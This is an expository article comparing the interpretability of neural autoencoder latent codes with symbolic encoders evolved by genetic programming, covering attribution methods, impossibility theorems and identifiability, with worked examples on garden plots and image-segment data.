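# Interpretability of Learned Latent Codes Compared with Symbolic Representations

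## Two ways to compress data into a few numbers

Dimensionality reduction replaces many measurements with a few numbers that preserve something useful about them. For example, a biologist who has measured the activity of thousands of genes in thousands of cells can use it to draw all the cells on a flat map. Any function that does the compressing is an encoder, and the few numbers it produces for an input are that input's latent code. An encoder can be a neural network with weights fitted to data, or a handful of short formulas found by a computer search. Looking at the formulas is not enough to determine whether people can inspect them more easily, as their appearance suggests, or how much expressive power they give up and how much more computation they require.

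*On genetic programming representations and fitness functions for interpretable dimensionality reduction* (Uriot, Alderliesten and colleagues, 2022) defines dimensionality reduction as turning a table with *n* rows and *p* columns into one with *n* rows and only *k* columns, where *k* is much smaller than *p*, while keeping some meaningful property of the original. That property may be the variance of the data, the distances between rows, or the ability to rebuild the original columns.

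| Plot | Width (m) | Depth (m) | Fence (m) | Area (m²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20 | 60 | 200 |
| B | 10 | 30 | 80 | 300 |
| C | 20 | 20 | 80 | 400 |
| D | 20 | 30 | 100 | 600 |

Two numbers can determine a whole row, because the fence and the area follow from the width and the depth. One way is to keep the width and the depth themselves. Another is to build two new columns, such as z₁ = width + depth and z₂ = depth − width. Each new column, seen as a function of the inputs, is a latent dimension. Plot A has the latent code (30, 10), which is enough to recover the whole row: the width is (z₁ − z₂)/2, the depth is (z₁ + z₂)/2, the fence is 2z₁ and the area is (z₁² − z₂²)/4. Some pairs of numbers don't determine the row. For example, the fence and the area determine the two side lengths but not which of them is the width, so a plot of 10 by 20 would have the same code as a plot of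 20 by 10.

### The neural autoencoder

With real data nobody knows good choices of z₁ and z₂ in advance. An autoencoder finds some by trial and correction. It consists of two neural networks joined at a narrow middle: the encoder turns a row into a latent code, and the decoder tries to rebuild the row from the code alone. In the simplest case each has a single layer, and *ARO* (2026), which applies an autoencoder to biological data, writes both out in full. In slightly simplified notation:

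h = s(Wx + b) for the encoder, and y = s′(W′h + b′) for the decoder.

Here x is the row, h the latent code and y the attempted reconstruction. W and W′ are tables of weights, b and b′ are lists of constants, and s and s′ are fixed curves, such as the sigmoid, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. For the garden plots and a code of two numbers, the first latent dimension would be

h₁ = s(w₁·width + w₂·depth + w₃·fence + w₄·area + b₁).

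The weights start at random values, so the first reconstructions are bad. The reconstruction loss measures their error, typically as the squared difference between x and y averaged over all rows. The computer works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower this loss, shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many times. Nothing in this procedure specifies what h₁ should stand for, and any code from which the decoder can rebuild the row is as good as any other. Larger autoencoders stack several such layers on each side.

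*The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) describes the older method of principal component analysis (PCA) in the same way, as an encoder and a decoder. Both are linear, meaning they are made of weighted sums, and can be calculated directly without trial and error. If both halves of an autoencoder are also linear and the loss is the squared error, the best solution is equivalent to PCA (*Generative Models*, 2026). The curves s and extra layers let an autoencoder represent relationships that PCA cannot. For example, two PCA components cannot rebuild the garden table exactly, because the area is a product of the sides and no weighted sum reproduces a product.

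*Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013) introduced the variational autoencoder, a variant whose encoder outputs a probability distribution over codes instead of a single code. This distribution is usually described by a mean and a spread for each latent dimension. Training adds a penalty that keeps these distributions close to a fixed one. According to *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), this discourages codes from gathering in isolated clusters with large empty regions between them.

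### Formulas that a search evolves

A symbolic mapping replaces the encoder with a short formula or program over named inputs for each latent dimension. A computer can store such a formula as an expression tree, with inputs and constants at the leaves and operations at the other nodes, and compute its value from the leaves up to the root. Expression size is the number of nodes in the tree, so width + depth has size 3 and depth × (width + 5) has size 5.

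Genetic programming searches for good trees by crudely imitating breeding. As a small example, suppose the search has only the widths and depths of the four plots and must find a formula for their areas. (Finding a formula that fits given data is called symbolic regression, whatever the method.) The search starts with random trees, four in this case, and scores each by adding up its errors over the plots.

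| Random tree | Values for A, B, C, D | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| width + depth | 30, 40, 40, 50 | 1,340 |
| 10 × depth | 200, 300, 200, 300 | 500 |
| width + 5 | 15, 15, 25, 25 | 1,420 |
| depth | 20, 30, 20, 30 | 1,400 |

The next step is selection by tournament, in which the program draws a few trees at random and makes the one with the smallest error a parent. Suppose 10 × depth wins one tournament and width + depth wins another. Crossover picks a node in each parent and replaces the branch at the first node with the branch at the second. If it picks the leaf "10" in the first parent and the leaf "width" in the second, the child is width × depth, which has an error of zero. Mutation replaces a random branch of a single parent with a new random branch. It might turn the bare tree "depth" into width × 7, which reduces the error from 1,400 to 1,080. The children form the next generation,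 and the program repeats the cycle of scoring and breeding.

A real search usually takes many more attempts. Uriot and colleagues used populations of 1,000 over 100 generations, and *Can Genetic Programming Do Manifold Learning Too?* (Lensen, Xue and Zhang, 2019) used a population of 1,024 over 1,000 generations.

Compression also has no column of right answers, so the score has to measure how much of the data's structure survives. Uriot and colleagues tried several scores, including the reconstruction error and the preservation of distances between rows. For each row, Lensen and colleagues ranked the other rows from nearest to farthest, before and after compression, and counted how many places each neighbour had moved. If the order N₁, N₂, N₃ becomes N₂, N₃, N₁, the shifts are two, one and one places. The score penalises a candidate much more for large shifts than for small ones. An autoencoder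 could not easily train on such a score, because a ranking changes in jumps and gives no smooth slope to follow, but genetic programming does not need one.

Each tree computes one number, but a latent code needs several. The usual solution is the multi-tree representation, in which each candidate is a set of *k* trees over the same inputs. The first tree computes the first latent dimension, the second tree computes the second, and so on. The set is scored as a whole, so the search can favor dimensions that complement each other, which separate searches for each dimension would not do. For the garden plots, one candidate would be {width + depth, depth − width}.

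Lensen and colleagues let crossover swap branches between any tree in one candidate and any tree in another, whereas Uriot and colleagues allowed it only between trees in the same position, to encourage each position to specialise. Cravens, Lensen and colleagues (2024), in *Genetic Programming for Explainable Manifold Learning*, let mutation add or remove whole trees, so the search also determines how many dimensions the code has. Uriot and colleagues also evolved a complete autoencoder from trees, with *k* for the encoder and *p* for the decoder. This requires six trees for the garden plots, but becomes unwieldy for a table with hundreds of columns.

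### Mappings and mere coordinates

PCA, autoencoders and evolved trees all produce a function that can be applied to new data. Given a fifth plot, the function returns a code without needing the first four again. Lensen and colleagues classify such techniques as mapping methods, as distinct from those that return only coordinates for the existing rows.

The best-known member of the second group is t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding, or t-SNE, a standard tool for drawing large datasets in two dimensions. It gives each row a point on the plane, then moves the points until the similarities between them match those between the original rows as closely as possible. Because t-SNE adjusts the positions directly, it produces no formula for calculating a point's position from its row. Poličar, Stražar and Zupan (2024), in *openTSNE*, add rows to a finished picture by running a further round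 of optimisation that moves only the new points. But someone who wants to know why a point lies on the left of the picture still has no function to examine.

Isomap and locally linear embedding fall between these two approaches. Uriot and colleagues could apply both to unseen rows, but neither gives a single formula for the whole dataset.

The two groups of methods can have the same goal, but one produces a mapping from data to coordinates and the other produces only the coordinates. For example, a neural network or a set of trees can learn to produce the kind of picture that t-SNE draws. *Evolutionary Computation and Explainable AI* (2024) describes GP-tSNE, which adapts t-SNE so that evolved trees compute the coordinates. A comparison of how well people can inspect encoders has to be limited to methods that produce a mapping, because the others have no encoder to inspect.

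### What "interpretable" can mean

Lipton (2016) complained in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that researchers often called their models interpretable without defining the word. Lipton distinguished explanations added afterward from transparency, a property of the model itself, and identified three separate notions of transparency.

Simulatability applies to the model as a whole. It requires that a person be able to take the input and the parameters and step through every calculation in a reasonable time. What counts as reasonable is debatable, but human patience limits the range. No family of models is inherently interpretable by this standard. A linear model with thousands of terms fails, as does a very deep decision tree, and a compact neural network may be more transparent than either.

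Decomposability means that each input, parameter and calculation should have its own intuitive explanation. Even a simple model therefore fails if its inputs are anonymous or heavily processed. Even a plain weight can mislead. In Lipton's example, the association between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the other inputs record old age, infancy or weak immunity.

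Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For linear models, one can prove that training reaches a unique solution. Lipton wrote that deep networks had no such guarantee in advance for a new problem. Genetic programming is little better in this respect, even when it produces a tidy formula, because its search is random. Lensen and colleagues repeated their search 40 times on each dataset to account for differences between runs.

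So Lipton warned against the common claim that linear models are interpretable and deep networks are not. Linear models have more algorithmic transparency, but they often need elaborately engineered inputs to match a deep network's accuracy. They then lose decomposability, while the deep network can use meaningful raw inputs. Any claim about interpretability should therefore specify which sense of the word is meant. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts models by the same three senses and describes symbolic regression as aiming at simulatability. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) turned the first two senses into survey questions with right and wrong answers.

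### A neural encoder is a formula too

Evolved trees and neural networks both provide explicit formulas. The expression for h₁ above is a complete formula, and a deeper encoder only nests more of the same. The two also use similar ingredients. Lensen and colleagues let their trees use addition, multiplication, constants, the sigmoid and another standard neural-network curve, the rectified linear unit. These are enough to write any encoder made of such units as an expression tree, provided the tree can grow large enough. The remaining differences are in length, support and the meaning of the parts.

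Length is the easiest to measure. Written as a tree, the formula for h₁ has 18 nodes, while width + depth has three. For a network with 100 inputs and one intermediate layer of 50 units, the tree for a single latent dimension has about 20,000 nodes and 5,101 fitted constants. Uriot and colleagues capped the depth of their trees at seven, which limits each one to a few hundred nodes. The gap can narrow without firm pressure towards small trees. In one pair that Lensen and colleagues evolved, the first tree used 73 features and the second just added two features together.

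Node counts are also a rough guide to difficulty. The formula sin(cos(exp(x))) has four nodes and the sum of four inputs has seven, yet most people would rather work out the sum. Cravens and colleagues describe an earlier scoring rule meant to reflect this. A variable scores 2, an addition scores the total of its branches, and a sine, cosine or exponential scores 2 raised to the power of the score of the expression inside it. The sum then scores 8 and the nested formula 65,536. Such a rule makes complexity measurable, but it is still a guess about what readers find hard, and Cravens and colleagues call interpretability subjective.

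The support of a latent dimension is the set of inputs it actually depends on. In a fully connected network, the support is normally every input, and the same is true of a PCA component. An evolved tree's support contains at most the inputs at its leaves, and sometimes fewer, because terms such as depth − depth cancel.

The meaning of the parts is harder to determine. Width + depth is half the length of the fence, which a surveyor would recognise, whereas a weighted sum inside a network seldom has a name. But a short formula can also be hard to interpret. One of the formulas that Uriot and colleagues evolved, for a dataset of image segments, is x₁₁ + x₈. It is trivial to calculate, but it is informative only to a reader who knows what those two columns measure and why anyone would add them.

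A researcher who uses one kind of encoder can still use the other's tools. *Extracting latent representations from X-ray spectra* (2025) used symbolic regression to relate an autoencoder's latent dimensions to measured brightness, and *Learning Prognostic Variables for AI Convective Parameterizations via Symbolic Distillation* (2026), a climate modelling study, looked for formulas that govern how a latent code changes over time. Both studies kept a neural network as the encoder.

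Mathematical analysis can show how much an output depends on each input, whether the data determine what a latent dimension means, and what each kind of encoder can express. Finding out how much these results matter in practice requires benchmark experiments, attempts to translate networks into formulas, tests with human readers, and work on images and language models, where the inputs are pixels and words.

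## Tracing one output back to its inputs

Tracing a latent dimension back to its inputs means finding which inputs can change it, in which direction and by how much. A reader can do this by hand for a short formula. A computer can calculate the same quantities just as exactly for a neural encoder, but there are many more of them and they vary from one example to the next. People therefore condense them into scores, which are easy to misread.

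### A formula with six inputs

Uriot and colleagues evolved the following latent dimension for the same image data as x₁₁ + x₈:

z = x₁₄ − x₁₇(x₅ + x₉) − x₁₈ + x₂

The dataset, the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Image Segmentation* (1990), has 2,310 rows. Each row uses 19 numbers to describe a 3×3-pixel square from an outdoor photograph. Uriot and colleagues number these inputs from x₀ to x₁₈ without naming them, so the names below assume that they kept the repository's order.

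| Input | Probable meaning | Partial derivative of z |
|---|---|---|
| x₂ | number of pixels in the square | 1 |
| x₅ | contrast between horizontal neighbours | −x₁₇ |
| x₉ | intensity, the average of red, green and blue | −x₁₇ |
| x₁₄ | excess blue, 2 × blue − (green + red) | 1 |
| x₁₇ | saturation | −(x₅ + x₉) |
| x₁₈ | hue | −1 |
| the other 13 | position, raw colour levels and so on | 0 |

A partial derivative is the rate at which z changes when one input rises and all the others stay fixed. The support of z consists of the six named inputs. The other thirteen do not appear in the formula, so their partial derivatives are zero for every possible row, and changing them never changes z. We can tell this from the formula without running an experiment.

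The formula also gives the exact effect of large changes. For example, a bluish square with a red level of 25, a green level of 45 and a blue level of 50 has an intensity of 40, an excess blue of 30 and a saturation of 0.5. If its contrast is 2 and its hue is −3, then z = 30 − 0.5 × 42 + 3 + 9 = 21. Raising the intensity by 10 lowers z by exactly 5, and raising the saturation by 0.1 lowers it by 4.2. Doing both lowers it by 10.2 rather than 9.2, because the formula multiplies the two inputs together, which adds 0.1 × 10 = 1 to the decrease.

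### A neural encoder with 211 parameters

For comparison, consider a small neural encoder with the same 19 inputs, ten intermediate units and one output:

h = c + v₁ tanh(u₁) + … + v₁₀ tanh(u₁₀), where uₖ = bₖ + wₖ₀x₀ + wₖ₁x₁ + … + wₖ₁₈x₁₈.

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve like the sigmoid, but it runs from −1 to 1. The encoder has 190 weights w, ten constants b, ten output weights v and one final constant c, which makes 211 parameters.

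Its derivatives follow from the chain rule. If xⱼ rises by a small amount, uₖ changes by wₖⱼ times that amount. The slope of tanh(u) is 1 − tanh²(u), and the output weight vₖ then scales the result. Adding up the ten units gives

∂h/∂xⱼ = Σₖ vₖ wₖⱼ (1 − tanh²(uₖ)).

xⱼ has no effect anywhere only if this sum is zero for every possible row. The slope of tanh is always positive, and the slopes of different units vary differently across the rows, so the terms cannot cancel everywhere unless some units are copies or mirror images of each other. Without such units, xⱼ drops out only if its weight is exactly zero in every unit that contributes to the output. Ordinary training does not drive all ten weights of an input to exactly zero, so the support is normally all 19 inputs.

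Some of those inputs may have very little effect. Since the slope of tanh never exceeds 1, the effect of xⱼ cannot exceed the sum of the ten products |vₖwₖⱼ|. If that sum is tiny, the encoder's owner can safely ignore the input on every row, even though its effect may not be exactly zero.

The effects also change from row to row. The slope of tanh is 1 at u = 0, about 0.42 at u = 1 and about 0.01 at u = 3, so a unit that responds strongly to an input on one row may barely respond on another. Suppose that only two units matter for xⱼ, with vₖwₖⱼ equal to 1 for the first and −1 for the second. The derivative is about 0.99 on a row where their u values are 0 and 3, and about −0.99 on a row where they are 3 and 0, so a small increase in xⱼ raises the output on one row and lowers it on the other.

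In the evolved formula, an input's effect on the output can also vary, but this is true of only three inputs, and each of those effects can be described in a few words. For example, the effect of intensity is minus the saturation. In the neural encoder, the effect of each of the 19 inputs depends on the values of all 19.

### The Jacobian

When a latent code has several dimensions, as most do, the Jacobian collects all their partial derivatives in one table, with a row for each latent dimension and a column for each input. The code that Uriot and colleagues evolved has two dimensions, z and a copy of the input x₁₈. Its Jacobian has 38 entries, of which 31 are zero for every example. In a neural encoder with two outputs, all 38 entries would normally vary between examples. Standard software calculates these entries exactly by applying the chain rule one layer at a time.

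The chain rule also works across several networks in a row. *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability* (2026) describes such a chain, which carries attributions from an autoencoder's latent dimensions back to a language model's internal activations and then to the words of the text.

Meneses, Ortigossa and colleagues (2026), in *FADEx*, estimate a Jacobian for methods such as t-SNE, which provide no function to differentiate. Around each point, they fit the linear map that best converts differences between neighbouring rows into differences between their positions in the picture. They then split this map into its main directions and derive a single score for each input, along with a measure of how much the picture stretches or squeezes that neighbourhood. They object to methods that give each input a separate score for each axis because its overall contribution is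 then hard to see, but those separate scores are needed to find out what one latent dimension depends on.

A Jacobian describes small changes, and its predictions get worse as the changes grow. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) measured this in the opposite direction, from latent dimensions to a model's output. When a latent dimension changed by about its largest observed value, the predicted effect nearly always had the right sign. At five times that scale, the prediction was usually off by more than half its size. For the formula for z, the prediction stays exact when only one input changes, because z is linear in that input.

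### Integrated gradients

An input can make a large difference to the output and still have a derivative of zero. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat after that. At an input of 2, the derivative is zero, although the input is the only reason the output is 1. A tanh unit with u = 3 has almost the same problem.

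Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients as a remedy. The user chooses a baseline x′, which stands for the absence of any signal. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the example x, averages the derivative along the way, and multiplies it by the distance that the input has moved:

IGⱼ(x) = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xⱼ dt.

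A computer approximates the integral with a sum over points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough, although a translation network needed up to 1,000.

Integrated gradients are complete: the scores of all inputs add up to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the output for the example and the output for the baseline. An input outside the support always scores zero. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with an output near zero, such as a black image for an object classifier. This advice is harder to follow when the output is a latent dimension, because a value of zero need not mean that anything is absent.

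The choice of baseline matters for the bluish square. One option is a row of zeros. Another is a plain grey square of the same intensity, with nine pixels and zeros for contrast, saturation, excess blue and hue.

| Input | Score from the row of zeros | Score from the grey square |
|---|---|---|
| excess blue | 30 | 30 |
| saturation | −10.5 | −20.5 |
| intensity | −10 | 0 |
| contrast | −0.5 | −0.5 |
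| hue | 3 | 3 |
| number of pixels | 9 | 0 |
| the other 13 | 0 | 0 |
| total | 21 | 12 |

Both columns are correct, but they explain different comparisons. Intensity scores zero in the second column because the two squares are equally bright, even though the formula depends on intensity.

The straight-line path is also a choice. Sundararajan and colleagues defended it as the only path that always gives equal scores to interchangeable inputs with equal values. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) points to later counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims and gives other sets of conditions that single out the method. Scores based on other paths are also complete, as *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes, so completeness cannot determine which path is right.

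SHAP, a popular alternative, averages an input's contribution over the different orders in which the inputs could switch from baseline to example. It can give a different answer from integrated gradients. When a function returns the smaller of two numbers, the baseline is (0, 0) and the example is (1, 3), integrated gradients assign all the credit to the first number, while SHAP assigns half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues admitted that preferring one answer to the other seems somewhat subjective.

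*MEDALLION* (Jung, He and colleagues, 2026) applies integrated gradients to one latent dimension at a time. It starts with an existing plot, for example from t-SNE, and trains a neural encoder to reproduce each point's coordinates from its row of data. It then calculates how much each input contributed to each coordinate. In a plot of immune cells based on 6,912 genes, the highest-scoring genes for B cells included CD79B and MS4A1, which biologists already use to recognise these cells. In another dataset, the ten highest-scoring genes for astrocytes, a type of brain cell, included no consistent markers. A decoder trained with the encoder also reconstructed the astrocytes poorly, which was some indication that their gene scores were unreliable.

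These results are encouraging, but the true scores for such a picture are unknown, so Jung and colleagues compared their scores on images of handwritten digits with those for classifiers trained to recognise the digits. For most digits, the agreement was better than for two earlier methods, though a classifier and a t-SNE picture need not depend on the same pixels. Jung and colleagues also warn that an encoder can reproduce a picture accurately while using the inputs differently from the method that produced it. This problem does not arise when researchers are studying the neural encoder itself.

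### Scoring a whole latent code

If nobody knows what the latent dimensions mean, it is unclear which of them to examine. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, avoid the choice by scoring the whole code at once. For an example x with latent code (f₁(x), f₂(x), …), they define a function of any other row r:

g(r) = f₁(x)f₁(r) + f₂(x)f₂(r) + …

They then apply an ordinary attribution method to g. In effect, each latent dimension's scores count in proportion to its value for the example.

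For garden plot A, with a width of 10, a depth of 20 and the latent code (30, 10), the function is 30(width + depth) + 10(depth − width), or 20 × width + 40 × depth. With a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients give the width a score of 200 and the depth a score of 800. The total is 1,000, which is 30² + 10². In general, the scores add up to the squared length of the code, minus a constant that depends on the baseline. Rotating the latent axes leaves the scores unchanged, which is convenient if the axes are arbitrary. But the width's score of 200 doesn't show that the width raises one latent dimension and lowers the other.

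Crabbé and van der Schaar tested the scores on encoders for digits, heartbeats and photographs by masking the highest-scoring inputs. Masking these inputs shifted the latent code much more than masking random ones did, and integrated gradients worked best for all three encoders. A high score can therefore indicate that an input matters to the code as a whole.

Scores for individual dimensions were harder to interpret, even in encoders designed to make each dimension meaningful. A latent code is disentangled if each dimension follows a different factor of variation in the data, such as the position or size of a shape. Crabbé and van der Schaar trained 120 variational autoencoders on each of two image datasets, varying the pressure towards disentanglement. They expected more pressure to reduce the overlap between the sets of pixels that different dimensions depend on. On digits, the overlap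 between the dimensions' score maps fell slightly as the pressure rose (a rank correlation of −0.15), but on simple shapes it increased (0.43).

They suggest, plausibly, that this happens because the edges of a shape reveal both its position and its size, so two dimensions can follow different factors and still depend on the same pixels. A map of important inputs cannot distinguish the two dimensions, but a formula could show how each one combines those inputs. The paper ends by proposing symbolic regression as a more radical way to interpret latent dimensions.

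### What the impossibility theorems prove

If a feature attribution method is complete and linear, a positive score does not in general mean that raising the input would raise the output, and a score of zero does not in general mean that the input doesn't matter. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Linear here means that when a function is a sum of separate one-input functions, each input's score depends only on that input's function. Integrated gradients and SHAP are both complete and linear.

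When a function has only one input, completeness requires that input's score to equal the output for the example minus the output for the baseline. Suppose the input is 0 at the baseline and 1 at the example, and three functions each output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the example. The first rises steadily, the second climbs to 1.5 at the halfway point and is falling when it reaches the example, and the third climbs to 1 early and stays flat. The input's score is 1 in all three cases, although a small increase in the input from its value at the example would raise the first output, lower the second and leave the third unchanged.

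The main theorem extends this to models with many inputs. Suppose someone knows only an input's score for one example and has to decide which of two ways the output responds to that input within a given neighbourhood of the example, such as rising or falling. For any decision rule, the worst success rate among rising models and the worst among falling models add up to at most 1, a total that a coin toss already achieves.

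The proof assumes that the input can vary continuously around the example and that some of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any local response with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Large enough networks of rectified linear units meet this last condition for local responses made of straight pieces. Linear models do not, and their scores are reliable. The encoder with ten tanh units also falls outside the theorem, because it cannot produce exact straight-line pieces, but its scores may still be unreliable. Bilodeau and colleagues studied the simple functions axⁿ − x, where the coefficient a is drawn from a normal distribution. For an example at x = 1 and a suitable baseline, the sign of the score contradicted the sign of the slope at least a quarter of the time.

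The theorem concerns worst cases, so it does not show how often scores mislead in practice. To find out, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They tested whether scores could predict both the direction of an input's effect and whether the output was sensitive to that input. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all cases. Plain derivatives and other local methods sometimes did much better on tables of measurements, but not on images.

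The derivative is provably reliable for small enough changes to the input. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the input and running the model again. In one of their examples, about 20,000 runs detect sensitivity to any of ten inputs more than 90% of the time, provided the output cannot change too abruptly. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that change together.

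Integrated gradients are no more trustworthy for an evolved formula than for a neural encoder. Intensity scored −10 or 0 for the bluish square, depending on the baseline, and neither score gives its local effect, which is −0.5. With the formula, however, a reader can find that effect without the score. Someone with a small neural encoder can also calculate derivatives and test changes with little computation, but must repeat this for each region of interest.

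### What the support of a formula leaves out

The support describes the formula, and it can be a poor guide to the data when inputs are related. In the image data, excess blue is exactly three times the raw blue level minus three times the intensity. The latent dimension therefore has the same value on every real row if it is written as

z = 3x₁₁ − 3x₉ − x₁₇(x₅ + x₉) − x₁₈ + x₂,

where x₁₁ is the raw blue level. This version has a different support, with raw blue in place of excess blue. The effect of intensity on the bluish square changes from −0.5 to −3.5. The two formulas differ only on rows that no photograph could produce, so the data cannot show which is right. The statement that raw blue has no effect is true of the original formula, but nobody can make a real square bluer without also changing its excess blue.

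In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) gave a computer-checked proof that when inputs are strongly related, no ranking of their importance can at once reflect the individual model, stay the same after retraining and put all the inputs in order. For two interchangeable inputs, retraining reverses the order half the time. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. Averaging over at least 25 models made reversals rare, but interchangeable inputs are then tied. They studied predictive models, not encoders, but their central argument requires only that equally good models can rank the inputs in opposite orders. Two runs of an evolutionary search can also differ in this way.

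Scoring related inputs as a group is another option. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that single-input scores fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs, and it also gives a positive result for group scores.

Correlations between inputs also undermine a cruder method of tracing neural codes. *Latent space projections and atlases* (2025) compares an autoencoder's latent dimensions with the average amount of grey matter in each brain region. A latent dimension can correlate strongly with a region the encoder hardly uses if that region varies with one the encoder does use.

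An evolved tree can also have leaves for inputs that do not affect its output, as in depth − depth. *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (2025) lists several kinds of excess in evolved formulas, including parts that do not influence the output and growth that does not improve the fit. Uriot and colleagues used only addition, subtraction and multiplication, so multiplying out the brackets and collecting terms reveals every input that cancels. There is no equally simple check for trees with sines and logarithms.

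If the numbering is right, only five of the six inputs in the simplified formula for z distinguish one square from another. The other, x₂, is the number of pixels, which is nine in every row. OpenML, a site that hosts a copy of the dataset, advises users to ignore this input because it is constant. It adds the same amount to z for every square, so it doesn't change the distances between squares. The search scored the formula by how well it preserved the ranking of those distances, so removing x₂ would not have improved the score.

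Interactions make it impossible to sum up an input's effect in one number. The effect of saturation is −(x₅ + x₉), which is −42 for the bluish square and zero for a black one with no contrast. An average over the dataset would hide this difference. *Interaction-Transformation Evolutionary Algorithm for Symbolic Regression* (2019) therefore proposes reporting an input's importance as an expression, the formula's partial derivative with respect to that input, and plotting how it varies. Aldeia and de França (2024), in *Interpretability in Symbolic Regression*, tested this approach on 100 known physics equations, where they could compare each explanation with the truth. Partial derivatives and SHAP were the most robust explanations in their benchmark. This supports using derivatives to describe a formula's behaviour, though they can become long when the formula is complicated.

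As with x₁₁ + x₈, tracing z back to its inputs doesn't explain why they belong together. The formula for z subtracts a hue from a colour difference and adds a pixel count, and no theory of images suggests that combination. The search kept the formula because it preserved the ranking of distances well.

### Neural encoders with few inputs

A neural encoder does not have to depend on every input. In the encoder with 211 parameters, an input no longer affects the output once its ten weights are zero. With a suitable training procedure, a penalty on each input's weights as a group can make them all zero. If only six inputs remain, the encoder has 81 parameters and the other thirteen inputs have exactly zero effect, as in the formula.

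Gates are a more direct way to limit which inputs a network uses. *Indirectly Parameterized Concrete Autoencoders* (2024) describes a method that puts a random on-off switch in front of each input and learns which inputs to keep while training the rest of the network. Other methods choose inputs separately for each example, so they can explain individual outputs, but they do not guarantee that an input left out for one example never matters for others.

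Abid, Balin and Zou (2019), in *Concrete Autoencoders for Differentiable Feature Selection and Reconstruction*, made selecting inputs the encoder's only task. The user decides how many inputs to keep. Each latent dimension starts as a mix of many inputs, and training gradually narrows it to one, while an ordinary neural decoder learns to rebuild the rest. On a large gene-expression dataset, the selected genes allowed better reconstruction than a widely used set chosen by experts. After training, each latent dimension is a copy of one input, equivalent to an expression tree with a single node, and all the model's complexity is in the decoder.

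Both kinds of encoder can therefore have small support, but a gate on an input applies to the whole latent code, whereas evolved trees can give each dimension its own support. A neural encoder would need separate gates, and largely separate networks, for each dimension. Gating also requires the same arbitrary choice between raw blue and excess blue. In a gated encoder with ten tanh units, the effect of saturation is still a sum of ten terms that depend on all six remaining inputs. The owner can be certain that the thirteen inputs with closed gates have no effect, but still needs derivatives, scores or repeated trials to understand the other six.

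## Whether the data fix what each dimension means

Knowing exactly how a latent dimension depends on the inputs is less useful if a second training run on the same data would produce a different dimension. A latent code is identifiable if the data and the training objective determine it. The data never determine the order of the dimensions, or whether a dimension that encodes position increases to the left or to the right. Researchers therefore prove identifiability "up to" certain changes, such as reordering the dimensions and flipping their signs.

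Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, separate two properties that earlier work often treated as one. A code is statistically identifiable if every successful training run produces the same code, apart from the permitted changes. It is structurally identifiable if it also matches the factors that generated the data, which an encoder can fail to do even when its code is the same on every run.

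### Rotating a code by 45 degrees

Suppose that a set of images shows a single square, and that only its position and size vary. After rescaling, both follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1), and they are independent of each other. An ideal encoder would return z₁ = position and z₂ = size. A second encoder rotates this code by 45 degrees:

r₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and r₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2.

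Its decoder first undoes the rotation by computing z₁ = (r₁ − r₂)/√2 and z₂ = (r₁ + r₂)/√2, and then draws the square as before. The reconstructions are unchanged, so the reconstruction loss is too.

The prior, the fixed distribution towards which a variational autoencoder pulls its codes, does not favor either encoder. If z₁ and z₂ are independent standard normal variables, their joint density depends only on z₁² + z₂². Since r₁² + r₂² has the same value, r₁ and r₂ are also independent standard normal variables. But raising r₁ by 1 moves the square by 0.71 and enlarges it by 0.71, and no ordinary word describes that combination.

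*Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius, 2018) gives the argument for any number of dimensions and any decoder. In its example, a code for faces has separate dimensions for head angle, skin brightness and hair length. After a rotation, one dimension is 0.75 × angle + 0.25 × brightness + 0.61 × hair length. The faces can be reconstructed as well as before, but the individual dimensions have lost their meaning.

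The two codes for the garden plots in the first section are related in this way, since (width + depth, depth − width) is (width, depth) rotated by 45 degrees and scaled by √2. An ordinary autoencoder has even more freedom because it has no prior, so its code can change in any way the decoder can reverse.

### The theorem of Locatello and colleagues

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that the problem also arises for distributions that, unlike the bell curve, do not look the same from every angle. Any two or more independent factors with a joint density can be reversibly transformed, in infinitely many ways, into new variables that have exactly the same distribution, although every new variable depends on every old factor almost everywhere.

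One such transformation converts each factor to a standard normal variable by matching percentiles, rotates the pair, and converts back. For example, if two factors are spread evenly over the unit square, a data point with values 0.84 and 0.50 has matching normal values of about 1 and 0. Rotating clockwise by 45° turns these into 0.71 and −0.71, which convert back to 0.76 and 0.24. Across the whole dataset, the new values are also spread evenly over the unit square.

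Suppose a method trained without labels finds a code that is perfectly disentangled with respect to the original factors. The same code is completely entangled with respect to the transformed factors, which would have produced exactly the same data with a suitably adjusted decoder. The method therefore cannot identify which set is real. Locatello and colleagues concluded that disentanglement requires built-in assumptions that favor some codes over others, and data that satisfy those assumptions.

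### Why variational autoencoders sometimes find the right axes

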